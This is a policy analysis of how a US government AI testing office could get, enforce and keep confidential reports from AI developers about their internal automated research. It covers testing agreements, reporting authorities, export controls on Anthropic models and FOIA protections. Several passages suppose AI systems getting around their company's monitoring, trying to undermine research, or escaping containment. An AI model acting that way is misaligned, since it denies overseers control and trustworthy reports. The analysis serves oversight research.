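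A low score would not prove that the company had exaggerated. Its engineers may have spent months building tools around the model, and its agents can use internal code and records of earlier experiments that CAISI does not have. For a fair comparison, CAISI would need to run its test inside the company's systems or get a copy of the tools. Either would require much more access than testing whether a model can answer chemistry questions.

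A high test score would leave most of the report unchecked, since it would not show how much the developer used its agents. To measure that use, CAISI would need records such as computing logs, permission lists and samples of human review. A developer could comply fully with a model-testing agreement without handing over any of these records.

### Models that never reach the public

The agreements' published terms are better suited to models that a company plans to release than to models it plans to keep internal. The 2024 announcement promised access to models before and after "their public release", which seems to assume that the models will be released. SC Magazine reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise welcomed an agreement for "pre-release testing of our future models".

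CAISI has tested unreleased models, but NIST's wording could cover either a model that was a month from launch in May 2026 or one that its developer was holding back because of its hacking abilities. The wording also does not establish whether a developer has to offer CAISI a model that it intends to use only for its own research, which could be the most important model for a reader interested in automated AI R&D.

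Even when a model is released, CAISI may receive it well after the developer's staff start using it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. On that schedule, a developer that gave CAISI a model two weeks before announcing it would already have used it internally for four weeks. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers can offer the government certain models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. If Anthropic had provided Mythos Preview 30 days before its announcement, CAISI would still have received it 12 days after internal use began. That may be early enough to fix a security flaw before launch, but a company could make large changes to its research process in those 12 days.

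An agreement could solve this by giving CAISI access at a model's first substantial internal use instead of at its release. Developers would have some grounds to object, because early versions change often and a company might have dozens of experimental models that never become important. The agreement would therefore need a threshold, such as the first time a company lets a model start experiments without approval, if that model is more capable than any it has released.

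### Developers that leave or never join

If a developer withdrew from its agreement, CAISI would probably lose access to the developer's next model and be unable to restore that access on its own. NIST has not announced any notice period or penalty for withdrawing. CAISI's staff would still know a great deal about the developer's earlier models, but that knowledge would soon be out of date.

Because a formal withdrawal would be noticeable, a developer could more easily stay in the agreement and offer less, for example by sending a model later than usual or omitting the version its own researchers use. Good relations with a government tester don't guarantee access to the next model. In 2025, Anthropic praised the results of giving CAISI and the UK institute deep access to its systems, but it later kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic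 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected US organizations could use that model, so the decision does not suggest that Anthropic would refuse CAISI. eWeek notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change its safeguards before launch.

In June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, according to the New York Times, as cited in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Reuters also reported that the administration had emailed Meta asking it to submit its models for review, and that Meta said in response to a press inquiry that it hoped to sign soon. It is unclear whether Meta has signed since. Whether it was the only one depends on which developers count as major. A well-funded startup that used all its models for research and sold nothing might not be counted,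 although its internal work could be just as important.

Chinese developers are also missing from the agreements. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and anyone can study models with public weights. But CAISI cannot expect DeepSeek to describe how its researchers use AI. A US reporting system is unlikely to solve this, and American developers may reasonably complain that officials would learn much more about them than about foreign competitors.

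### How far goodwill can go

The case for building on the agreements is that much of what is needed already exists. CAISI has contacts inside five companies, a way to test models in classified settings, and experience with information that could do serious damage if it leaked. Anthropic reports daily communication with its government testers during critical periods and argues that outsiders find more complex flaws when they work with a system for a long time. A new office would still have to earn that access.

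The agreements are also easy to change. CAISI and its first two partners have already renegotiated theirs once, and NIST describes the 2026 versions as flexible enough to keep up with AI's progress. CAISI and a company could add a section on internal research within months, while passing a bill might take years. Companies might also write more openly to technical staff they know than to a regulator that could fine them for what they admit.

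However, developers may be less frank about their internal research than they have been about security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help the companies secure their systems. A company that reveals a weakness in its safeguards gets expert help with fixing it. If it reveals that agents now run most of its experiments with little supervision, the government would benefit much more than the company, which may get only further questions and perhaps new restrictions.

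Companies have motives besides goodwill. In May 2026, sources at leading developers said they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps" and partly to get defensive tools to cybersecurity staff faster, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The threat of regulation can persuade a company to sign an agreement, and might persuade it to accept a few questions about internal research, but it also gives the company a reason to make its answers reassuring. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. That order probably made other companies' lawyers more careful about what they tell the Commerce Department, whether or not it had anything to do with CAISI's tests.

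Dependence on voluntary access could affect CAISI's behavior too. If its staff suspected that a developer's agents could start large training runs without approval, and the company declined to provide the logs, they could press the matter and risk losing early access to the next model, or drop it and keep testing. An official whose main job is testing might sensibly drop it, especially if the next model could have dangerous hacking abilities. There is no public evidence that CAISI has made such a choice. Its work on ChatGPT Agent shows that it will report embarrassing flaws to a developer, but OpenAI had invited it to look for them.

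The agreements seem better suited to checking reports than to obtaining them. A law could require every large developer to file reports, and CAISI could use its existing access to test some of what they wrote. In the meantime, it could try asking developers to complete a short questionnaire for each model it receives. The questions could cover when internal use began, how much computing power the model's agents use, what they may do without approval, and how staff review their work. Even incomplete answers would help CAISI learn which questions companies can answer easily and which definitions confuse them. It might be best for people outside the testing team to ask the questions, so that the testers would be less likely to lose access to the next model over a disputed answer.

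## Legal power to require a report

CAISI has no power to demand answers, so a developer could ignore such a questionnaire without breaking any law. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, used its stronger powers in 2024 to make AI companies report on their work.

### What the law lets CAISI do

No statute creates CAISI, so the office can do only what the law allows NIST to do. NIST's general functions, in the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), include developing measurements, testing systems, helping industry improve its technology, and advising government and industry on technical problems. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a separate section that directs NIST to support standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI. Neither section lets NIST demand documents, inspect a company or fine it. Congress does not appear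 to have changed this since, and the main bills that would create such powers were still pending in early December 2026.

CAISI can probably accept reports that developers choose to send. Its officials would struggle to advise the government on automated AI R&D without information about it, and NIST's director may approve activities similar to those on the statutory list. The 2020 provisions also required NIST to write guidance on voluntary data sharing between companies and federal agencies, although that guidance was meant to advance AI research, not to oversee it.

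NIST may also make contracts on whatever terms its director considers appropriate. CAISI could therefore ask a developer to sign a contract that requires a report every three months. Unlike the first testing agreements, this contract would be legally binding, but the developer would have to agree to the clause. If the developer then failed to report, the government could sue, and a court would have to put a dollar value on the missing report. CAISI might do better to offer something in return, such as testing in a classified setting, and withhold it until the report arrived, although CAISI wants that testing as much as the developer does.

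### The 2024 reporting requirement

The government has required confidential reports from AI developers before. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Secretary to collect information from companies developing certain powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prepare American industry to support national defense. The act also lets the president require reports, issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Earlier presidential and departmental orders had passed these powers to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so BIS collected the information instead of CAISI's predecessor.

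On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory one-time survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, such models. On September 11, it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required regular reporting.

Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or
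- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, and with connections between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The two thresholds are fairly consistent. A cluster that just met the second, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach the first in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 percent of the maximum the same run would take 29 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

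Companies would have sent their notifications on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would have replied with detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, BIS could have demanded a new version within 14 days, and done so again if that version was also incomplete. Companies would have had seven days to answer follow-up questions, though they could have asked for more time. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

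The questions had to cover training and development, the security of the training process, who owned and held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. BIS was interested in tests of whether models could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy themselves. It did not propose to ask how much of a company's research was done by AI, though it probably could have, because the list of topics was open-ended and included any activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

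The rule would have worked less well for sudden changes in a company's research, because it did not require a filing when a material change occurred. Suppose a developer handed most of its experiments to agents on April 16, the day after a notification. Its next notification would be due on July 15. Even if BIS asked about agents that same day, the answer might not arrive until August 14, four months after the change.

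However, it would not have taken companies much work. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. Divided among ten companies, that is 500 hours each, or about a quarter of a full-time employee's year. A report on automated AI R&D would take longer to prepare, especially if it included staff surveys, but the cost would still be small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

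BIS never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but did not change the Defense Production Act. A president could presumably issue a similar instruction as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

Officials would have to connect their questions to national defense. In 2024, BIS argued that the government needed to know how reliable and secure AI models were because manufacturers of military equipment were using them. It also pointed out that the act treats the international competitiveness of American industry as relevant to defense. This second argument would better support requests for internal research reports, since a company whose AI speeds up its research could quickly overtake foreign rivals. It is a weaker basis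 for asking how carefully a company's staff supervise its AI agents, although officials could reasonably answer that the military should not depend on models that nobody has checked.

This history suggests that CAISI could take part in mandatory reporting without new legislation. BIS could require the reports under the Defense Production Act and have CAISI's staff help write the questions and interpret the answers. The Commerce Department gave BIS its authority under the act, so the Secretary might also be able to give some of it to NIST. Either arrangement would cover companies that refuse to take part voluntarily. But developers would then be reporting, directly or indirectly, to an agency that can restrict their business.

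### The June 2026 executive order

The Trump administration's approach is nominally voluntary. On June 2, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

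The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, who takes part through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and nobody from Commerce is on the order's list of people to consult about that decision. The order leaves CAISI with only an indirect, advisory part in the government's main program for examining unreleased models, though CAISI may be more involved in practice because NIST's director also runs it for now.

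The framework would also miss much of what an internal research report should cover. Officials decide which models are covered by measuring their hacking abilities in a classified test, so a model that excels at designing AI experiments but is mediocre at hacking could fall outside the framework. The order also shares the gaps of the testing agreements. Developers need not explain what their own staff do with a model, and a model that a company keeps to itself has no release date from which to count back 30 days.

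Trump's new framework resembles Biden's mandatory requirement fairly loosely, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the two as closely matched. Biden's order required companies to answer questions about models and the computing clusters used to train them, whether or not they planned a release, while Trump's invites them to hand over a model shortly before release. Biden's approach was much better for learning about internal research.

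The June order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without citing an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. The disclaimer does not mention reporting, so a later order could require internal research reports without contradicting it, but that order would still need a legal basis such as the Defense Production Act.

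The White House announced that it had met the August 1 deadline for the framework, but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework might include questions about internal deployment, although the order does not require this.

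### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to force a developer to withdraw two models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. Commerce usually sets them through public rules, but it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

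Anthropic received its letter, signed by Secretary Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a license before it could give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This included foreign customers in any country and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

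Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two sides disagree about what led up to this. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

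Anthropic also said that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, but it did not say whether CAISI was involved. According to public accounts, the order resulted from a private company's demonstration, and there is no sign that Commerce used anything Anthropic had told CAISI in confidence. Still, the episode shows that a developer can cooperate with government testers and face a restriction a few days after launch.

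Commerce relaxed the controls on June 26, allowing selected American organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. In the letter granting this, Commerce wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no further detail, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). DW reported that the department lifted the remaining controls a few days later, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the original letter. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that Commerce set no criteria for doing so.

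The legal basis is doubtful in places. For years, BIS had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreign competitors can train their own models on large numbers of answers, but finds it a poor match for the existing rules. The provision Commerce cited is also tied to military intelligence in particular countries, while the order covered all foreigners. Rozenshtein, however, thinks the overall legal framework is at least plausible, and that some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out cyberattacks.

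A customer of Anthropic sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Such a lawsuit can take many months, but Anthropic had to obey the order within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How voluntary a report to CAISI would be

CAISI did not and could not issue the June 12 letter, but the Commerce Secretary, who signed it, oversees both NIST and BIS. If CAISI asked a developer for a report on its internal research, the developer would know that the Secretary could make its next product launch very difficult.

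OpenAI's experience that month suggests that a request can be enough. On June 26, at the government's request and without any public order, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a broader launch by July 8, and calls the whole arrangement "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, which is not one of the president's opponents, reached much the same conclusion about the June order.

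There is less evidence that officials use this pressure to get information about internal research. Both cases concerned hacking abilities and the release of a product, and no public account describes officials threatening a company for not explaining how it used AI in its own work. Export controls are also an awkward way to obtain a report, because they restrict transactions with foreigners, and withholding a report is not an export. Commerce could require reports as a condition of granting a license or lifting controls, much as it obtained commitments from Anthropic, but those conditions would bind only the company that accepted them.

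A company that keeps its best model internal could still be quite exposed to this kind of pressure, even though it has no customers to lose. The June 12 letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the legal argument for controlling their use is stronger than the one for controlling customers' use, at least for employees who can access the model's weights. If a developer with 500 researchers, 200 of them foreign nationals, received a similar order for an internal model, 40 percent of its research staff would have to stop using that model until Commerce granted a license. Rozenshtein warns that such controls could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

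A large developer would probably find it hard to refuse a direct request from CAISI if the Secretary supported it. Refusal is legal, but five companies have already signed testing agreements, and few executives would want their company to stand out by refusing. A small company with no products and few foreign employees would have much less to fear.

Pressure is less likely to produce frank reports. Suppose a company is deciding whether to mention that an internal model recently got around its monitoring. If its lawyers think there is a 5 percent chance that the admission would lead to a 19-day suspension costing $400 million, the expected cost of including it is $20 million. Leaving it out of a voluntary report costs nothing unless somebody finds out. The lawyers would probably recommend replacing the admission with a general statement about the company's continuing investment in oversight.

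The pressure could plausibly make companies more open. In June, the government learned of the alleged weakness from a third party and, according to Sacks, acted because Anthropic would not fix it. A developer that reported a problem itself, along with a plan to fix it, might expect better treatment than one whose business partner reported it first. But Commerce has not published a policy of treating such companies leniently, so a company has to guess how it would be treated, and the guess may depend on its relations with the administration. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some observers wondered whether the government was singling the company out. If developers on bad terms with the White House write more guarded reports, CAISI would have trouble comparing companies and might wrongly conclude that the frankest one had the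 worst problems.

NIST's statute bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from regulating a company using information the company gave NIST to help develop voluntary standards against cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The rule does not seem to cover model testing or reports on internal research, but Congress could extend it to them. A complete ban on regulatory use would go too far, since officials who read about an imminent danger need to be able to act on it. Forbidding penalties based on a company's honest admissions might work, if agencies could still take emergency measures and had to explain each one to the company in writing. The Secretary of Commerce could promise some of these protections immediately, though a later Secretary could withdraw the promise.

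### Late, thin and false reports

Suppose a developer has agreed to send CAISI a report by July 15 and nothing arrives. CAISI can send a reminder, complain to the company's executives, or raise the matter with the Commerce Secretary. It cannot impose a daily fine or order the company to stop using the model until the report arrives. Suspending its joint work with the developer might put little pressure on the company, which would then have one fewer test to prepare for.

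A thin report is harder to deal with than a refusal, because the company can claim to have cooperated. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS could have sent incomplete answers back every two weeks until they were complete, and it could have used subpoenas and inspections. CAISI can ask better questions and point out that another developer answered them, if that wouldn't reveal the developer's secrets. It cannot obtain computing logs or interview engineers without the company's permission. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, has argued that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient after recent failures to contain AI agents. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases, and more insight into internal deployments.

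False reports carry some legal risk even under a voluntary scheme. A general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to the government, and it would probably apply to voluntary reports. But the Justice Department would have to bring the case and prove that someone knew the statement was false. It might be able to do so if a company reported zero subversion incidents while its security team had a list of 30. It would find this very difficult if the company had defined "incident" so narrowly that none of the 30 qualified, or had simply left the subject out. CAISI could refer its suspicions to prosecutors, but it could base them only on its own model tests and whatever else the company had chosen to provide.

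## Keeping the reports secret under existing law

If a developer did send CAISI an honest report, existing law would probably keep most of it from competitors and the press. An exemption in FOIA and a criminal statute called the Trade Secrets Act would protect it, as would the law on CRADAs if the company signed one. These laws would do much less to stop other agencies from using the report against the company.

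### What FOIA allows CAISI to withhold

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and any privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a "person", which includes a company. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., defines a trade secret narrowly, as a valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making goods. A new training method might qualify, but the share of research done by AI agents probably would not. For most of a report, CAISI would have to show that the information is commercial, came from outside the government and is confidential.

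The Supreme Court made the last of these easier to show in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. For decades, courts had usually asked whether releasing such information would cause a company substantial competitive harm, or make it harder for the government to get similar information later. The D.C. appeals court had made information easier to protect if a company submitted it voluntarily. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It now matters much less whether a company submitted the information voluntarily.

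The words "at least" left open whether the assurance is necessary. Trial judges in Washington treat a missing assurance as only one factor, while some other courts have assumed that the government must give one. Under the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*, an express or implied assurance makes the information confidential, provided the company keeps it private. An agency can remove that confidentiality by announcing that it will publish what it receives. One California court treated a loan form's references to FOIA and the Privacy Act as a warning that disclosure was possible. CAISI should therefore put a clear promise of privacy in any agreement or reporting form, and make sure standard legal notices don't undermine it.

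The harder question may be whether the information is commercial. Figures on computing budgets almost certainly are, but a log of incidents in which AI systems tried to undermine research is a less certain case. In 1998, an Illinois court held that records of medical emergencies on flights were not commercial merely because the airline was a business. In 2021, a New York court was not persuaded that details of Volkswagen's compliance program were commercial, although a Washington court accepted that claim for reports on a bank's compliance with sanctions. The D.C. appeals court said in 2023 that harmful commercial consequences do not by themselves make information commercial. A developer could reasonably argue that its log describes the research process behind its products. That argument is strong for the details of each experiment but weaker for the number of incidents.

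Information that the government generates itself falls outside Exemption 4. In 1969, a court held that the results of government tests on hearing aids did not come from the manufacturers, even though the hearing aids did. If CAISI tested a model to check a developer's report, the scores might also fall outside the exemption. Exemption 4 would still protect CAISI's notes where they summarized the company's information. A separate exemption for internal deliberations might cover its staff's opinions.

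### The Trade Secrets Act and CRADAs

Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition* (2004). The Trade Secrets Act removes most of that discretion by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority. Besides trade secrets, the act covers information about a company's operations and "style of work", which describes much of an internal research report fairly well.

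Before 2019, the D.C. appeals court held that the act covered at least everything in Exemption 4, so officials generally could not choose to release exempt information. The *Argus Leader* decision widened the exemption, which may now cover some information that the act does not. CAISI could choose whether to withhold or publish that information. The act applies to both voluntary and compulsory reports, even without a promise of confidentiality or a contract.

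A CRADA would give a developer firmer protection. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* permanently bars the government from disclosing information that the laboratory obtains from the company through the joint work, if that information is confidential under Exemption 4. For results of the joint research that would be confidential if they had come from the company, the laboratory's director may provide protection, including an exemption from FOIA, for up to five years. The agency can authorize up to 30 years if the information might need that long to reach commercial use.

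Suppose a developer gives CAISI its computing logs, and together they test how well the developer's agents complete 100 research tasks. The logs would be the company's own information, protected for as long as they stayed confidential. The scores would be a joint result, and if the tests produced them in March 2027, the director could normally protect them until March 2032, but would have to decide to do so. Without that decision, a requester could argue that the scores were government test results and therefore outside Exemption 4.

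CAISI already uses a CRADA for its partnership with Scale AI, FedScoop reports, but may not use one for the testing agreements. A CRADA must also concern specified research or development. A joint study of how to measure automated AI R&D would fit that requirement well, and companies could supply their internal data for it. An agreement that only required companies to file quarterly reports would be a weaker fit, and a court might decide that the reports did not come from joint research.

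### A journalist asks for a report

Advocacy groups already use FOIA to investigate the government's dealings with AI companies. In March 2025, ADF (2025), a conservative legal group, published a request to NIST for messages between the AI Safety Institute's staff and members of its consortium that contained words such as "misinformation". Protect Democracy Project's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked BIS and a White House office for the administration's unpublished testing framework and the names of participating companies. NIST can also expect lawsuits. Americans for Prosperity Foundation filed *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), which names NIST as a defendant, 57 days after sending the department a request.

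Suppose a journalist writes to NIST on Monday, March 1, 2027, asking for the report on automated research that a particular developer sent CAISI in January. NIST normally has 20 working days to decide, which gives it until March 29. The search should be quick, because the journalist has described a single document and CAISI knows where it is.

NIST would first have to consider whether it can admit that the report exists. In 2015, a Washington court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security program because releasing them could have affected the companies' business. The 2023 ruling on commercial consequences has weakened that argument. If the developer has already advertised its work with CAISI, NIST would probably have to confirm that it holds the report.

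The developer marked its report as confidential, so NIST sends the developer a written notice. (NIST could skip this step if it had already decided to withhold everything.) *Confidential commercial information*, the Commerce Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a company seven working days to object. If the notice arrives on March 8, the developer has until March 17, or until March 22 if NIST grants an extension. The department treats silence as consent to release. NIST also tells the journalist that there may be a delay, without revealing what is in the report.

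The developer's lawyers must identify each passage they want withheld and explain why the exemption covers it. They should include sworn evidence of how the company protects the information, such as access limits, confidentiality agreements and markings on documents. Courts have rejected unsworn letters from companies as hearsay. The lawyers must also keep secrets out of the objection, because the journalist could request it too.

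NIST's FOIA staff then go through the report line by line, since FOIA requires them to release any part they can reasonably separate from exempt material. They withhold the division of computing power and the descriptions of experiments. They release a success rate that is no longer private because the company has already put it on its website. After some argument, they decide that the details of each subversion incident are commercial information but the number of incidents, 30, is not.

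NIST must also be able to show that releasing anything it withholds would foreseeably cause harm. Courts disagree about what this means. Judges in Washington want an explanation of how release would damage the company's business and so discourage others from sharing information. In 2022, one of them accepted that an agency could reasonably fear that companies would become less candid, but found its explanation too vague. A California court has held that the loss of privacy is sufficient harm. CAISI would be wise to prepare a specific explanation, for instance that a competitor could infer the size and timing of the developer's next training run.

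NIST tells the developer that it will release the number of incidents. If that notice arrives on March 29, the release could come on April 7, again seven working days later. The developer can file a "reverse FOIA" suit to stop the release. *Chrysler* allows such a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, though FOIA itself gives the developer no right to bring one. The developer would probably argue that the release violates the Trade Secrets Act.

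The journalist can appeal within the Commerce Department and then sue for the withheld pages. If NIST had missed its deadline, the journalist could have skipped the appeal, as the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) did in April when it sued over other agencies' records. The judge reviews NIST's decision afresh, and NIST has to justify what it withheld, usually with an index that describes each record and the reason for withholding it. After a year or two of litigation, the journalist might have a heavily redacted document and the number 30. That number alone could make a damaging headline, and the developer might define "incident" more narrowly in its next report.

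### Routes that FOIA does not close

FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. A committee could ask CAISI for a report and issue a subpoena if CAISI refused. CAISI could ask the committee to keep the report private but would have little control over whether it did. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a member could read a passage aloud in a hearing without much legal risk.

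The law is less clear about sharing within the executive branch. The Trade Secrets Act permits disclosures that the law authorizes, which probably include most official exchanges between agencies. The CRADA law's ban on disclosure has no list of permitted recipients, so a developer could argue that CAISI may not give its report even to BIS. An agreement could settle the matter by naming the agencies that may read the report and for what purposes. The list should be short. In 2021, a court found that the Agriculture Department had disclaimed confidentiality by telling borrowers that it might share their information with other agencies and, in some cases, the media.

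A developer may worry most about enforcement. Exemption 4, the Trade Secrets Act and the CRADA law restrict disclosure, but they do not prohibit an agency from using a report it properly has. If CAISI told BIS that a developer's agents had got around its monitoring, BIS could consider that when deciding whether to restrict the company's models. The existing limit on regulatory use of information that companies give NIST covers only some work on cybersecurity standards.

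Someone suing a developer could also demand the company's own copy of a report. FOIA exemptions govern requests from the public, not the exchange of evidence in lawsuits, so the judge would decide whether the document was relevant and who could see it. A protective order might limit access to the lawyers on each side. Companies should be especially careful about including legal advice in a report. In 1996, a Missouri court held that a company kept its attorney-client privilege after giving legal analyses to a federal agency, but many courts are less willing to preserve the privilege after such a disclosure.

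The Trade Secrets Act is the main deterrent to leaks by CAISI's staff. The maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, plus dismissal. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must prove the employee knew the disclosure was forbidden, which would be easier if every page were clearly marked. The Act may also not cover employees after they leave. Its text, *Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code, covers anyone who "is or was" on assignment to an agency from a private company, but it has no similar wording for former federal employees. Other laws against stealing trade secrets might still apply to someone who took a report to a new job, but they would be hard to enforce against a former reader who only remembered which research methods had failed at a competitor.

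Legal penalties are even less useful against foreign hackers, so much would depend on how CAISI stores the reports. NIST ought to know how to do this well, since it writes the computer security standards that other federal agencies follow. But the announcements of the testing agreements do not describe where CAISI keeps developers' files or who can open them. CAISI has access to classified settings for testing, but that does not show it could store a large collection of company reports there. The reports would also need protection for longer than the details of the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which lost most of their value to attackers once OpenAI fixed the flaws. A description of a developer's research methods might stay valuable for a year or more.

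CAISI could reduce the risk by having its staff read the most sensitive pages on the developer's computers without taking copies. FOIA would probably not apply to those pages either, because it covers only records that an agency has created or obtained. But CAISI would depend on the company to preserve the pages unchanged, and its staff would find it harder to compare one quarter's report with the next.

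### A stronger model from infrastructure security

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. In the 1990s, a presidential commission found that owners of critical infrastructure, the systems the country most depends on, were reluctant to tell the government about weaknesses in them. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* notes that one proposed remedy was to exempt such information from FOIA. The act did so and also limited what officials may do with the information.

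If a company voluntarily submits qualifying information with a short written statement invoking the act, the U.S. Code (2024) exempts both the information and the company's identity from FOIA. If the company submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Officials may use it only for the act's purposes, with exceptions for criminal cases, Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. State open-records laws do not apply, and the company does not lose legal privileges by sharing the information. The act also requires uniform procedures for receiving and storing submissions. Officials can issue public warnings if they protect the source.

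In the example above, a similar law would probably have kept the number of incidents secret, because NIST would not have needed to decide whether that number was commercial. It would also have given the developer some protection against enforcement. Agencies and plaintiffs may still use the same facts if they obtain them independently, so reporting an incident does not rule out enforcement or a lawsuit over it.

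A developer cannot get this protection today by adding the act's statement to a report for CAISI. The act covers only submissions to the Department of Homeland Security, and most facts about automated AI R&D do not concern the security of infrastructure. Its definition of "voluntary" also excludes information that the department obtains by using its legal power. A similar law for CAISI would therefore protect voluntary reports, but not reports that Congress required.

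A more recent law on cyber incidents avoids that problem by exempting both compulsory and voluntary reports from FOIA. The table compares these laws.

| Protection | Must the report be voluntary? | Is an assurance of privacy necessary? | Is a signed agreement necessary? | Would it cover a report to CAISI today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA Exemption 4 | No | Unsettled, but an assurance helps greatly | No | Yes, for most commercial details |
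| Trade Secrets Act | No | No | No | Yes, against disclosure by federal employees |
| CRADA: company's information | No, but the company must agree to the CRADA | Same as Exemption 4 | Yes | Only if the report is part of joint research |
| CRADA: joint results | No, but the company must agree to the CRADA | No, but the director must decide to protect them | Yes | Only for results of joint research |
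| Critical Infrastructure Information Act | Yes | No, but the company must invoke the act | No | No |
| Cyber incident reporting law | No | No | No | No |

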